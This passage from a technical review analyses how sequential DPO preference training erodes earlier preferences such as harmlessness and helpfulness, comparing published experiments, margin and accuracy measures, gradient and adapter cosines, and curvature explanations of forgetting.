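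Lin and colleagues also report enough Llama 3 scores to calculate how much harmlessness the second round removed. The SFT model scored 46.73, and DPO on harmlessness alone raised this to 90.38. A second round, training helpfulness on UltraFeedback, removed 55% of that gain with DPO and 63% with SPO. Both losses are clearly large, but the difference between them is within sampling error.

These results don't closely test the version of SPO that Lou and colleagues recommend. Lin and colleagues trained for three epochs per dimension with a learning rate ten times as high, and gave SPO equal weights across dimensions. If they put those weights into MODPO's formula, as their description suggests, the two-round runs correspond to α = 1 instead of 0.1. That should have given stronger protection, which makes the lack of a benefit for Llama 3 after two rounds more surprising. They were also comparing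 SPO with their own method and may have spent less effort on tuning it.

MODPO performed much better in these experiments than in the token test. SPO had the higher average score across dimensions in seven of the eight settings, but by less than 0.2 points in two of those seven. The largest difference was about 10 points, on Mistral with UltraFeedback after two rounds.

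## Plain sequential training across four pairs of objectives

The SPO experiments used sequential DPO as a baseline for another method, while Bhandari and colleagues studied sequential DPO itself. They trained one model on four pairs of objectives, in both orders, and scored both objectives after every round. The earlier preference weakened in some cases, held steady in others, and grew stronger in one pair of objectives.

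### Design and main results

Bhandari and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that already works as an assistant. They trained LoRA adapters amounting to about 1% of its parameters, for one epoch per objective. They used up to 9,000 pairs per objective from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, 7,000 from UltraFeedback, and about 2,000 from HelpSteer2.

They scored held-out pairs of responses by the log-probability margin, with the original Llama model as the fixed reference, and did not generate any text. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. An accuracy of 80% therefore means that the model favors the preferred response more than the original model did on 80% of pairs. It may still give the rejected response a higher probability on some of those pairs.

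The table follows the objective trained first. The original model has a margin of 0 and an accuracy of 50% on every objective.

| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | Margin after round one | Margin after round two | Accuracy after round one | Accuracy after round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.925 | 0.707 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.731 | 0.228 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
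| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.071 | 16.930 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.622 | 1.230 | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | Honesty | 8.195 | 15.114 | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction-following | 5.331 | 13.114 | 82.4% | 84.1% |

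In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training removed 69% of the helpfulness margin, and helpfulness training removed 24% of the harmlessness margin. Although this dataset contains no flipped pairs, training on either objective alone pushed the other below the original model's level. Helpfulness accuracy was 38.1% after harmlessness training alone. In both training orders, accuracy on the earlier preference stayed above 50% after round two, so the forgetting was partial.

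The margin losses in HelpSteer2 were smaller, at 7% for verbosity and 22% for coherence. The loss in coherence looks worse when measured by accuracy, which fell by 9 of the 16 percentage points it had gained. The second rounds were also short because there was so little data. The coherence round had about 58 training steps and the verbosity round 69, compared with 281 in HH-RLHF. Longer rounds might have erased more.

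In UltraFeedback, both margins grew substantially in the second round, but the two objectives are barely distinct. Training on honesty alone brought instruction-following accuracy to 85.8%, slightly above the 85.1% from training on instruction-following itself. If two rewards were identical, an ideal second round would double the implicit reward, and the margins grew by factors of 1.8 and 2.5. Accuracy rose by only 2.7 and 1.7 points, which is within sampling error on 700 test pairs, so the second round mostly widened margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly. UltraFeedback training also took 875 steps per round, three times as many as in HH-RLHF (though with smaller batches), so the compatibility of the objectives may not be the only reason for its large margins.

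### Why accuracy can fall while the margin rises

Harmlessness held up in PKU-SafeRLHF. After harmlessness training, helpfulness accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%, but the average helpfulness margin nearly doubled.

Accuracy counts every pair equally, whatever the size of its margin, whereas a few pairs with very large margins can dominate the average margin. Suppose seven of ten pairs have a margin of 1 and the other three have −0.3. The average is 0.61 and the accuracy is 70%. If four pairs then rise to 5, two move to 0.5 and four fall to −2.2, the average doubles to 1.22 while accuracy drops to 60%.

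Harmlessness training could easily spread the margins in this way, because it creates very large gaps between safe and unsafe responses. The helpfulness margin should rise sharply when the more helpful response is also the safer one, and fall just as sharply when it is the less safe one. Harmlessness training alone had the same effect, raising the average helpfulness margin to 0.761 but accuracy to only 51.4%. Bhandari and colleagues treat the accuracy drop as the clearer evidence of forgetting, which seems right because the model now favors the more helpful response, relative to the original model, on fewer pairs than before.

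### The two effects nearly add up

For the ideal case, the derivation predicts that the implicit rewards from two rounds of sequential DPO add. Bhandari and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of this, because they trained on each objective first, and therefore alone, in one of the two orders. For each objective, the table compares the actual margin after both rounds with the sum of two margins, one from training only on that objective and one from training only on the other objective in its pair.

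| Objective | Own training | Other objective's training | Sum | Actual, if trained first | Actual, if trained second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| Verbosity | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 3.780 |
| Coherence | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 1.023 |
| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 0.622 | 0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 | 1.575 |
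| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 14.071 | 1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | 13.184 |
| Instruction-following | 8.195 | 6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 | 15.745 |
| Honesty | 5.331 | 7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 | 13.572 |

All sixteen actual margins are within 27% of the sum, and most are much closer. So training on the second objective changes the margin on the first by roughly the same amount whether or not the model has already learned the first. In HH-RLHF, for example, harmlessness training lowers the helpfulness margin by about half a point, which appears as forgetting only when helpfulness is trained first.

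Coherence is the clearest exception. Verbosity training barely affected coherence in a fresh model, but it lowered the coherence margin by 0.205 in a model that had just learned coherence. This looks more like ordinary forgetting, where a model loses something it learned even though the new objective doesn't conflict with it.

The sums also explain why the order made little difference to the final models. On every objective, the final accuracies from the two orders differ by less than 4 percentage points. The difference between the 69% and 24% losses in HH-RLHF therefore reflects the objectives more than their order. In both orders, the final model has a harmlessness margin of 0.6 to 0.7 and a helpfulness margin of 0.2 to 0.3.

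Every accuracy drop in the first table is more than 2.5 standard errors, but those standard errors only reflect the choice of test pairs. Bhandari and colleagues used a single random seed, so variation between training runs could explain some of the smaller differences. They also tested one model size, trained only LoRA adapters and stopped after two rounds. They didn't test SPO or any other protective method, so their results can't show how much of the loss such a method would have prevented.

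### Other tests of training order

Two other papers compare both orders by evaluating models' actions or writing. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained language models that carry out tasks, called agents, on safety and helpfulness. Training on safety first produced a large improvement in safety, and later helpfulness training reversed only a small part of it. In the opposite order, the final model resembled one trained only on safety.

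The paper measures how far safety persists with the ratio

persistence = [Safety(S, H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)]

where S is a model trained only on safety, H is one trained only on helpfulness, and (S, H) is one trained on safety and then helpfulness. A value of 0 means that the helpfulness round fully reversed the safety training, and 1 means that the model is as safe as if that round had never happened. A corresponding ratio measures whether helpfulness persists through safety training.

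For Bhandari and colleagues' accuracies, the ratio is 78% for harmlessness and 62% for helpfulness in HH-RLHF, and 101% and 38% respectively in PKU-SafeRLHF. As in the results for agents, helpfulness training erodes safety less than safety training erodes helpfulness.

Lin and colleagues found weaker persistence in text written by Llama 3. After DPO on helpfulness alone, with data from UltraFeedback, 38.46% of responses to harmful requests were harmless, a smaller share than for the SFT model. The persistence of harmlessness is 54%, calculated from this score and their scores for harmlessness training alone and for both rounds.

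They also ran plain DPO in the opposite order, with helpfulness first, and its harmlessness and helpfulness scores averaged 68.72. They report an average of 64.41 for harmlessness first, but this is probably a misprint, because the two separate scores in their main results average 69.41. If so, order made almost no difference here either, as SACPO's theorem predicts for the ideal case.

### What happens to individual pairs

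Averages can also hide losses on some pairs behind gains on others. To check for this, Bhandari and colleagues computed a second margin for each pair, the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. They sorted the pairs by their margin after round one and divided them into quarters, with the lowest quarter containing the pairs on which the model least favored the preferred response.

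In the table, a positive number means that the margin on the earlier objective grew in round two. (Bhandari and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

| Earlier objective | Pairs that gained | Average change | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 47.5% | −0.013 | −0.025 | −0.009 |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 39.3% | −0.042 | 0.000 | −0.093 |
| Verbosity | 60.9% | +0.023 | −0.011 | +0.083 |
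| Coherence | 43.1% | +0.004 | +0.035 | −0.019 |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 71.8% | +0.080 | +0.032 | +0.151 |
| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 51.3% | +0.024 | +0.017 | +0.064 |
| Instruction-following | 80.8% | +0.314 | +0.106 | +0.805 |
| Honesty | 78.3% | +0.332 | +0.019 | +1.027 |

The paper's main text and appendix label some of these rows differently. The labels here follow the appendix, which gives the objective trained first. The HelpSteer2 test-pair counts support this choice because they match the verbosity and coherence test sets. The appendix's quarterly figures also average to the means in the main text.

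Even in UltraFeedback, where both objectives improved overall, about one pair in five did not gain. The highest quarter of honesty pairs gained more than fifty times as much as the lowest quarter. In HH-RLHF, the highest quarter of helpfulness pairs lost the most, while the lowest quarter did not change.

Part of this last pattern, for helpfulness in HH-RLHF and for coherence, could come from sorting pairs by their round-one margin. Sorting puts pairs that happened to do unusually well in the highest quarter, and such pairs tend to fall back after any further change to the model. This can't explain the results in PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, where the highest quarter gained the most.

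A pair can also have a high margin after round one because the starting model already had that preference. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, followed individual pairs through DPO training. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. It mostly widened the gap on pairs the model already ranked correctly. The highest quarter therefore probably contains many preferences that the original Llama model already had. Sorting pairs by how much their margins changed during round one would show more directly what happened to newly learned preferences.

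For verbosity, the per-token margin rose on average, but the reward margin, which adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens, fell by 7%. Differences in length can produce this. If log-probability falls by 0.005 per token for a preferred response of 300 tokens and by 0.010 per token for a rejected response of 100 tokens, the per-token margin rises by 0.005. But the total falls by 1.5 for the preferred response and only 1.0 for the rejected one, so the summed margin falls by 0.5 before multiplication by β. Because the preferred response is usually longer for verbosity, conclusions about forgetting depend on which margin researchers choose.

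### Forgetting item by item in general knowledge

The argument for looking at individual items appeared earlier in research on knowledge. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that a model which forgets one US president does not make up for it by recalling another. They count the questions whose answers changed from right to wrong after a training stage, and separately count those that changed from wrong to right. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between these counts, so accuracy can stay the same while many answers change.

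Some answers change only because the model was guessing. With k options per question, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance as

(1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after) / (k − 1)

and subtract it from the observed share. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, this correction is 2 percentage points. It assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. It doesn't cover other randomness in the generated answers, which Harmon and colleagues sampled with some variation.

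The study applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of knowledge and culture, but improved mathematics. Larger models generally forgot less. Some apparent forgetting occurred because models no longer followed the answer format, for instance by putting the answer inside computer code. Averaging the weights of earlier and later models did not reliably help.

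These results concern knowledge from pretraining, so they don't show whether a harmlessness round erodes helpfulness. But the counting method would be useful for preferences, because refusing one dangerous request doesn't compensate for fulfilling another. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the drop in helpfulness accuracy from 67.3% to 57.4% means that at least 9.9% of pairs changed from a positive to a non-positive margin. The share could be as high as 42.6% if other pairs moved the opposite way, and the published averages don't narrow this range.

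### Why SPO's test on PKU-SafeRLHF came out differently

Lou and colleagues also trained for harmlessness and then helpfulness in their test on unaltered PKU-SafeRLHF data. Sequential DPO did poorly on harmlessness in that test, but Bhandari and colleagues found no loss of harmlessness with the same dataset family and training order.

The most important difference is probably the data. In Bhandari and colleagues' selection, many harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe response, and the preferred responses in the helpfulness pairs are mostly benign, so helpfulness training would rarely have rewarded harmful answers. Helpfulness training alone raised harmlessness accuracy from 50% to 73.5% and increased the harmlessness margin more than the helpfulness margin. An earlier preference is easy to retain when training on the later one also improves it. Lou and colleagues instead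 used an early version of the dataset, whose annotation rules allowed a harmful response to be ranked as more helpful.

The starting models may matter too. Lou and colleagues started from an SFT model, so the model had to learn most of its refusals in the harmlessness round. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already refuses many dangerous requests, and that behaviour might be harder for a later round to remove. Lou and colleagues also passed about six times as many pairs through each round and used a lower β, both of which allow more change, but their learning rate was one fifth as high, which allows less.

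The two tests also measure different things. Lou and colleagues' win rates compare answers written by two final models. Bhandari and colleagues measured the same model before and after a round of training, but only on responses from the dataset. A model could keep its harmlessness margin on those responses and still write more harmful answers itself.

It is harder to attribute everything to the harmlessness data because Lin and colleagues also took theirs from PKU-SafeRLHF, yet harmlessness in Llama 3's generated text fell by 24 points after helpfulness training on UltraFeedback. The different helpfulness data or the different measure could be responsible. Testing how Bhandari and colleagues' models answer harmful requests before and after the helpfulness round would separate these explanations.

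### Margins and generated text

When a margin grows while both responses become less probable, the probability they lose goes to other responses, which may be better or worse than either. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

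*ACPO* (2026) gives an example from models that process both images and text. During DPO training, the implicit reward of the preferred response rose and then fell to about 2, while that of the rejected response fell to about −25, leaving a margin of about 27. Other methods ended with nearly the same margin but a more probable preferred response. The large harmlessness margins in PKU-SafeRLHF could therefore come mainly from making particular unsafe responses less probable, without making refusals much more probable.

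Razin and colleagues found catastrophic displacement even when they trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" became more probable. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is closely related to Bhandari and colleagues' starting model, to refuse unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate instead dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

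Their analysis traces the effect to pairs whose two responses look alike to the model. For each response, they add up the model's internal representations (vectors of numbers) at every token, giving h⁺ for the preferred response and h⁻ for the rejected one. The similarity score is

⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ − ‖h⁺‖²

A higher score means that training on the pair is more likely to lower the probability of the preferred response. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals.

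By this account, displacement should matter less for the PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness pairs that contrast a refusal with an unsafe answer, because the two responses differ clearly. It may matter more in a helpfulness round, where both responses often answer the same question in similar ways. If two benign answers lose probability, it could go to another benign answer or to something harmful, and a margin on fixed pairs doesn't show which.

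Experiments confirm that the two measures can diverge. Chen and colleagues measured how often a 2.8-billion-parameter model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one during DPO training, and how often GPT-4 favored its generated answers (the win rate). Both measures rose while the model was still close to its reference. Later in training, the model kept getting better at ranking fixed pairs, but its win rate declined. This happened before ordinary overfitting, since the loss on test data was still falling.

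Zhang and Ranganath (2025) generalize the objection in *Preference learning made easy*. They require an evaluation to score responses higher when people prefer them and to weight each response by how often the model produces it. They prove that only a form of win rate meets both conditions. Accuracy on fixed pairs fails the second because the model may almost never write those responses. Fixed pairs can still help find where a preference has changed, but they can't show on their own that a model's behaviour has stayed the same.

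Researchers have also tried to reduce displacement directly. A common remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards giving the preferred response a high probability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that this term largely suppresses the decline, but it includes no comparison run without the term. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, removing pairs with similar responses worked better than adding the term. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model. The modified loss reduced displacement in experiments, but it is based on a condition that has only been proved necessary, so meeting that condition doesn't guarantee that preferred responses will keep their probability.

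## What gradients and weight changes show about the cause

The simplest explanation for forgetting in round two is that the two objectives push the model's weights in opposite directions. Bhandari and colleagues found almost no such opposition in any of their eight runs, so they doubt that it is the main cause. But their measurements are a weak test, because the gradient measurement was also near zero for two objectives that strongly reinforced each other, and the weight measurement mostly reflects the random numbers that training started from.

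### How the angles were measured

At 5 to 8 points in each second round, Bhandari and colleagues took the gradient that the model had just computed on the new pairs. They then computed a second gradient, from the DPO loss on a fixed batch of pairs from the earlier objective, and restored the first so that training continued unchanged. The cosine of the angle between the two is

cos(g_new, g_old) = ⟨g_new, g_old⟩ / (‖g_new‖ · ‖g_old‖)

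As with the inner product for single pairs, a negative value means that a small step on the new objective harms the old one, and a value near 0 means that the step has little immediate effect on the old one. Both gradients cover only the LoRA adapter's 83,886,080 weights.

Bhandari and colleagues also compared the saved adapters. Let S₁ be the list of all adapter weights after round one and S₂ the list after round two. The relative movement is ‖S₂ − S₁‖/‖S₁‖, and the adapter cosine is the cosine between S₁ and S₂ − S₁. A strongly negative adapter cosine would suggest that round two was undoing round one.

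| Dataset | Order | Earlier margin in round two | Gradient cosine | Relative movement | Adapter cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | Fell | −0.004 | 9.19% | −0.007 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Fell | −0.007 | 9.14% | −0.007 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | Fell | 0.000 | 4.54% | −0.002 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | Fell | −0.002 | 5.12% | −0.002 |
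| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | Rose | −0.003 | 9.31% | −0.001 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Rose | +0.028 | 9.09% | +0.004 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, honesty | Rose | +0.004 | 16.12% | +0.002 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instruction-following | Rose | −0.001 | 16.02% | +0.001 |

All the angles are within two degrees of a right angle. Bhandari and colleagues think gradual drift, differences in signal strength or the absence of old data fit these results better than direct opposition does. They call the evidence suggestive because it covers only adapter weights and one fixed batch of old pairs. The absence of old data is more a condition for all the other explanations than a rival to them, since old pairs in the training batches would counteract any loss of earlier preferences.

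### Why a cosine near zero is weak evidence

A cosine of −0.007 is small, but its magnitude is 64 times what two random directions would typically produce in 83.9 million dimensions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that a random direction in n dimensions has about d/n of its squared length inside any fixed d-dimensional subspace. For a single direction (d = 1), this gives a typical cosine magnitude of 1/√n, or about 0.0001 here.

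However, real gradients are not uniformly random. If they vary mainly within 20,000 dimensions, a cosine of 0.007 is typical of chance. The spread of the 5 to 8 measurements in each run would help show whether the run's average differs from zero, but Bhandari and colleagues report only the averages. The signs of the cosines are also inconclusive. Five of the seven nonzero gradient cosines have the sign that matches the change in the earlier margin, but coin tosses would do at least that well 23% of the time.

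A better test is whether the cosines are large enough to explain the changes in the margins. At the start of round two, a small step along the new gradient changes the two margins in the ratio

change in old margin / change in new margin = cos(g_new, g_old) · ‖g_old‖/‖g_new‖

If the gradients are equally long, a cosine of −0.007 means that each point gained in harmlessness margin lowers the helpfulness margin by 0.007 points. In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness margin fell by about half a point for each point gained. By this estimate, the measured opposition is about 70 times too weak to explain that drop, which supports Bhandari and colleagues' reading.

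The UltraFeedback results give a reason to doubt the measured cosine. In the second rounds, the old margin rose about as much as the new one, which by the formula implies a cosine near +1, but the measured values were +0.004 and −0.001. If the method can't detect strong agreement between objectives, it may not detect strong opposition either.

Noise likely pulls the measured cosines toward zero. Each new gradient came from at most one training batch, which held 32 pairs, or 8 in UltraFeedback. Such a gradient has one component shared across the whole dataset and another specific to the few pairs used. The specific component makes the gradient longer, but on average it adds nothing to the inner product with a gradient from other pairs. If the shared component accounts for a fraction s of each gradient's squared length, the measured cosine is about s times the true one. With s at 1%, a true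 cosine of −0.5 would be measured as −0.005.

A single cosine for the whole adapter can also hide opposition in particular parts of the model. For example, if parts that carry a tenth of the weight in the average have a cosine of −0.5 and the rest have +0.05, the overall cosine is −0.005. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, found that conflict between safety and general skills varies widely among attention heads, the components that let a model relate one token to others. They scored each head by its gradient conflict and by how much general skills depended on it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, safety training on the highest-scoring quarter of heads lowered average general performance by 10.1 points, compared with 4.8 for the lowest-scoring quarter, with similar safety. Because the score combines two quantities, the result doesn't isolate the effect of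 gradient conflict. The study also used supervised training and examined conflict between safety and general skills, rather than between two preferences.

### The adapter norm is mostly random initialization

The adapter cosine has a different problem. A LoRA adapter adds a multiple of BA, the product of two thin matrices, to each frozen weight matrix. Bhandari and colleagues put the entries of every A and B into one list. In the library they used, training starts by default with B at zero and A filled with random numbers, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation. The adapter therefore has no effect on the model at first, but its list of weights already has a large norm.

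Bhandari and colleagues do not report this starting norm, but a short calculation gives it. The usual setting, which also appears in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_automodel.components._peft.lora*, draws each entry of A uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The average squared entry is then 1/(3d). At rank 32, A has 32d entries, so its expected squared norm is 32/3 whatever the size of the layer. Bhandari and colleagues adapted seven matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, or 224 in all, which gives

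‖S₀‖ ≈ √(224 × 32/3) ≈ 48.9

where S₀ is the list before any training. The norms they report after round one are between 48.77 and 49.44. Almost all of S₁ is therefore the random starting point, assuming they kept the default. (The two HelpSteer2 norms are about 0.2% below the calculated value, which the calculation doesn't explain.)

The adapter cosine thus mainly compares the round-two change with the adapter's random starting weights. Suppose round one moved the adapter about as far as round two did, at right angles to those weights. If round two then reversed everything round one had learned, the adapter cosine would be only −0.05 to −0.16, depending on the dataset. On this scale, the −0.007 in HH-RLHF would correspond to a cosine of about −0.08 between the changes made in the two rounds. That is far from a reversal, and a slight overlap between the round-two change and the random starting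 weights could also produce the −0.007.

The relative movement is misleading for the same reason. In UltraFeedback, the adapter's norm was 48.88 at the start and 49.44 after round one. If the movement was at right angles to the starting weights, round one moved the adapter by about √(49.44² − 48.88²), or 7.4. Round two moved it by 8.0, which is only 16% of the norm but about as large as the estimated movement in round one.

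Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues found in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) that the A matrix contains little information about what a model has learned. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on several tasks with LoRA. When training started from the same random numbers, the A matrices ended up similar even when the tasks differed, while the B matrices were similar only when the task was the same. A measure dominated by A is therefore poorly suited to comparing two preferences.

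Comparing the products BA would avoid the problem. Bhandari and colleagues note that these products represent the change to the model more directly, but that writing them all out can take a lot of memory. For a cosine, this isn't necessary, because

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = trace[(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)]

and both matrices in parentheses are only 32 by 32. The saved adapters are enough to compute it.

Weight changes over a whole round should also be much less noisy than gradients from single batches. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compared DPO training runs on LLaMA-3.1-8B with three random seeds and found that the weight changes for the same preference had an average cosine similarity of about 0.998. With so little variation between runs, even moderate opposition between helpfulness and harmlessness should be visible.

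### Forgetting through curvature

Updates at right angles to the old gradient can still cause forgetting if the old loss is curved. For a weight change Δ, the old loss changes by approximately

L_old(θ₁ + Δ) − L_old(θ₁) ≈ ⟨∇L_old(θ₁), Δ⟩ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

The first term depends on the angle between the update and the old gradient. The second term contains the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. It doesn't depend on that angle, and it grows with the square of the distance the weights move.

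Suppose the gradient of the old loss has a length of 0.1 and the update has a length of 4.5, about as far as the weights moved in HH-RLHF. If the cosine between the update and the gradient is 0.007, the first-order term raises the old loss by 0.003. A curvature of 0.01 along the update would add another 0.10, more than thirty times as much.

However, curvature turns the old gradient as the model moves, so updates that began at right angles to it come to oppose it. The old loss therefore can't rise steadily while every update stays at right angles to the old gradient, and measurements later in the round should show negative cosines. An average over the round could hide when this happened, but it would usually still be negative if the measurements were accurate.

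The random part of each step is an exception. Its average cosine with the old gradient is zero, but if the old loss forms a narrow valley, random steps across the valley still raise that loss because it increases on both sides.

Springer and colleagues analyse how the path of training bends. If g is the gradient of the new loss, the model's displacement after a short training time t is

θ(t) − θ₁ ≈ −t·g + (t²/2)·(∇g)g

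The first term may avoid the few directions to which an old skill is sensitive, while the second bends the training path into them. Springer and colleagues prove that if this bending is strong enough, the drift into those directions initially grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time. The damage is proportional to the square of the drift, so it initially grows at least as fast as t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

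The simplest version of the proof assumes that the starting model fits the old skill perfectly, which never happens with DPO on pairs that have one label each. Springer and colleagues' experiments test whether the overlap between weight changes and sensitive directions predicts a loss of safety, but they don't test the t⁴ law itself. The overlap mostly distinguished damaging datasets from benign ones when Springer and colleagues trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA, as Bhandari and colleagues did.

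Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, provide more direct evidence that forgetting doesn't require strongly conflicting examples. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on small sets of harmless examples, chosen for high gradient conflict with safety, for low conflict or at random. All three choices damaged safety to a similar degree. After training on 100 examples, the steepest curvature for safety in one component of the final layer was 11.2 times as high as before, compared with 1.2 times for a general knowledge task. A Hessian measured before the later round of training could therefore underestimate the damage. But these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, not DPO on a second preference.

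### Steep directions in continual learning

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured how much curvature contributes to forgetting when a network learns one task after another. They assume that training on the old task has reached a minimum, where the first-order term disappears. The increase in the old loss is then approximately

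½ · a · ‖Δ‖² · c

where c is the average curvature over all directions and a is the curvature along the update divided by that average. A random update has an a of about 1.

The tests used image classifiers that learned one part of the CIFAR-100 dataset and then another. In other tests, the second task was a rotated version of the first, or the model switched from classifying images to judging the sentiment of sentences. Nearly 10% of the update's squared length lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions, and *a* reached about 1,000. Random weight changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting. The first-order term predicted little of the actual loss and sometimes predicted an improvement, while the second-order term matched the early rise well.

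Peng and colleagues' explanation is that training on the old task leaves a network responding strongly to only a few directions. The gradient for one layer passes through the weights of the others, which concentrate it in those directions. The same weights determine where the old loss is steep, so the new updates fall in the same small subspace as the steep directions. In the simplified networks they analysed, this requires at least two layers and becomes stronger with depth. They call the effect adversarial because the new updates act like an attack on the old task where it is most vulnerable. Their theory covers only networks without nonlinear operations, and only the first training step on the new task.

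In preference training, a would probably not be as high. Peng and colleagues used no pretraining and gave the network a new, random output layer for each task, whereas Bhandari and colleagues began with a capable assistant and kept its output layer. The DPO loss also continues to slope downwards on pairs with one label, so the first-order term doesn't disappear.

The sequential DPO results only partly fit the curvature explanation. At a minimum of the old loss, curvature can only increase that loss, so it can't explain why both UltraFeedback margins grew. UltraFeedback also had the largest adapter movement, which should have caused the most damage if distance were the deciding factor.

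In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin about equally whether it came before or after helpfulness training. Direct opposition between the two objectives would explain this. Damage to a newly learned preference would not explain it, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was already a helpful assistant and so had some helpfulness to lose. This is a reason to suspect that the objectives oppose each other and that the gradient measurements failed to detect it. Coherence fits the curvature account better, because verbosity training eroded it only after the model had learned it.

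### Measurements that would separate the causes

The most useful test, which needs no gradients, is to move the model in a straight line from its weights after round one to its weights after round two and score the old pairs along the way. If direct opposition caused the drop in the old margin, the margin should fall roughly in proportion to the distance. If curvature caused it, the margin should stay nearly flat at first and then fall faster, with only about a quarter of the drop at the halfway point. The helpfulness margin in HH-RLHF fell by 0.503, so the halfway drop would be about 0.25 under direct opposition and 0.13 under curvature. Interpolating the products BA, rather than A and B separately, keeps the model's weights on a straight line.

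Moving the model's weights in random directions, by the same distance as the second round of training moved them, would show whether the size of the change is enough to erode the earlier preference. If these random changes do little harm, as in Peng and colleagues' experiments, the direction of the second round's update must matter.

The gradient test also needs a control for noise, which two separate batches from the same objective can provide. If g′ denotes a gradient from a second batch of the same size, then

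true cosine ≈ cos(g_new, g_old) / √[cos(g_new, g′_new) · cos(g_old, g′_old)]

If the cosines in the denominator are close to zero, the batches are too small for the test to be informative. Larger batches would help. UltraFeedback could serve as a check, since a working method should find a clearly positive cosine there. Repeating the calculation for each layer and attention head would reveal any opposition that cancels out in the total.

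These tests address how the later round lowers the old margin, but not whether it erases or only overrides what the model learned. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples could restore refusals, and that starting the response with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the success rate of harmful requests without changing any weights. The models had apparently kept much of what they had learned about safety. For a preference such as helpfulness, a researcher could compare how many old pairs the model needs to regain its earlier margin with how many it needed the first time.

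## Trials of other ways to protect earlier preferences

SPO protects an earlier preference by changing how much the model learns from each new pair. Other methods limit how far the second round moves the model, mix old data with the new, keep new weight changes away from old ones, or drop some of the new pairs. Few trials of these methods compare the result with a model trained on all dimensions at once, which would show whether training in sequence makes the model worse.

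### The strength of the second round

SACPO replaces β with β/λ in the second round, and a developer controls the balance between the earlier and new preferences through that value. For the earlier conflict pair with φ₁ = −20, if training stops when the pair's weight is 0.05, a second-round value of 0.1 moves the gap by 29.4 and reverses the first preference. A value of 0.2 moves it by 14.7, so the first preference survives. But the higher value also weakens the new preference on pairs that don't conflict, whereas SPO is meant to slow learning only on the conflict pairs.

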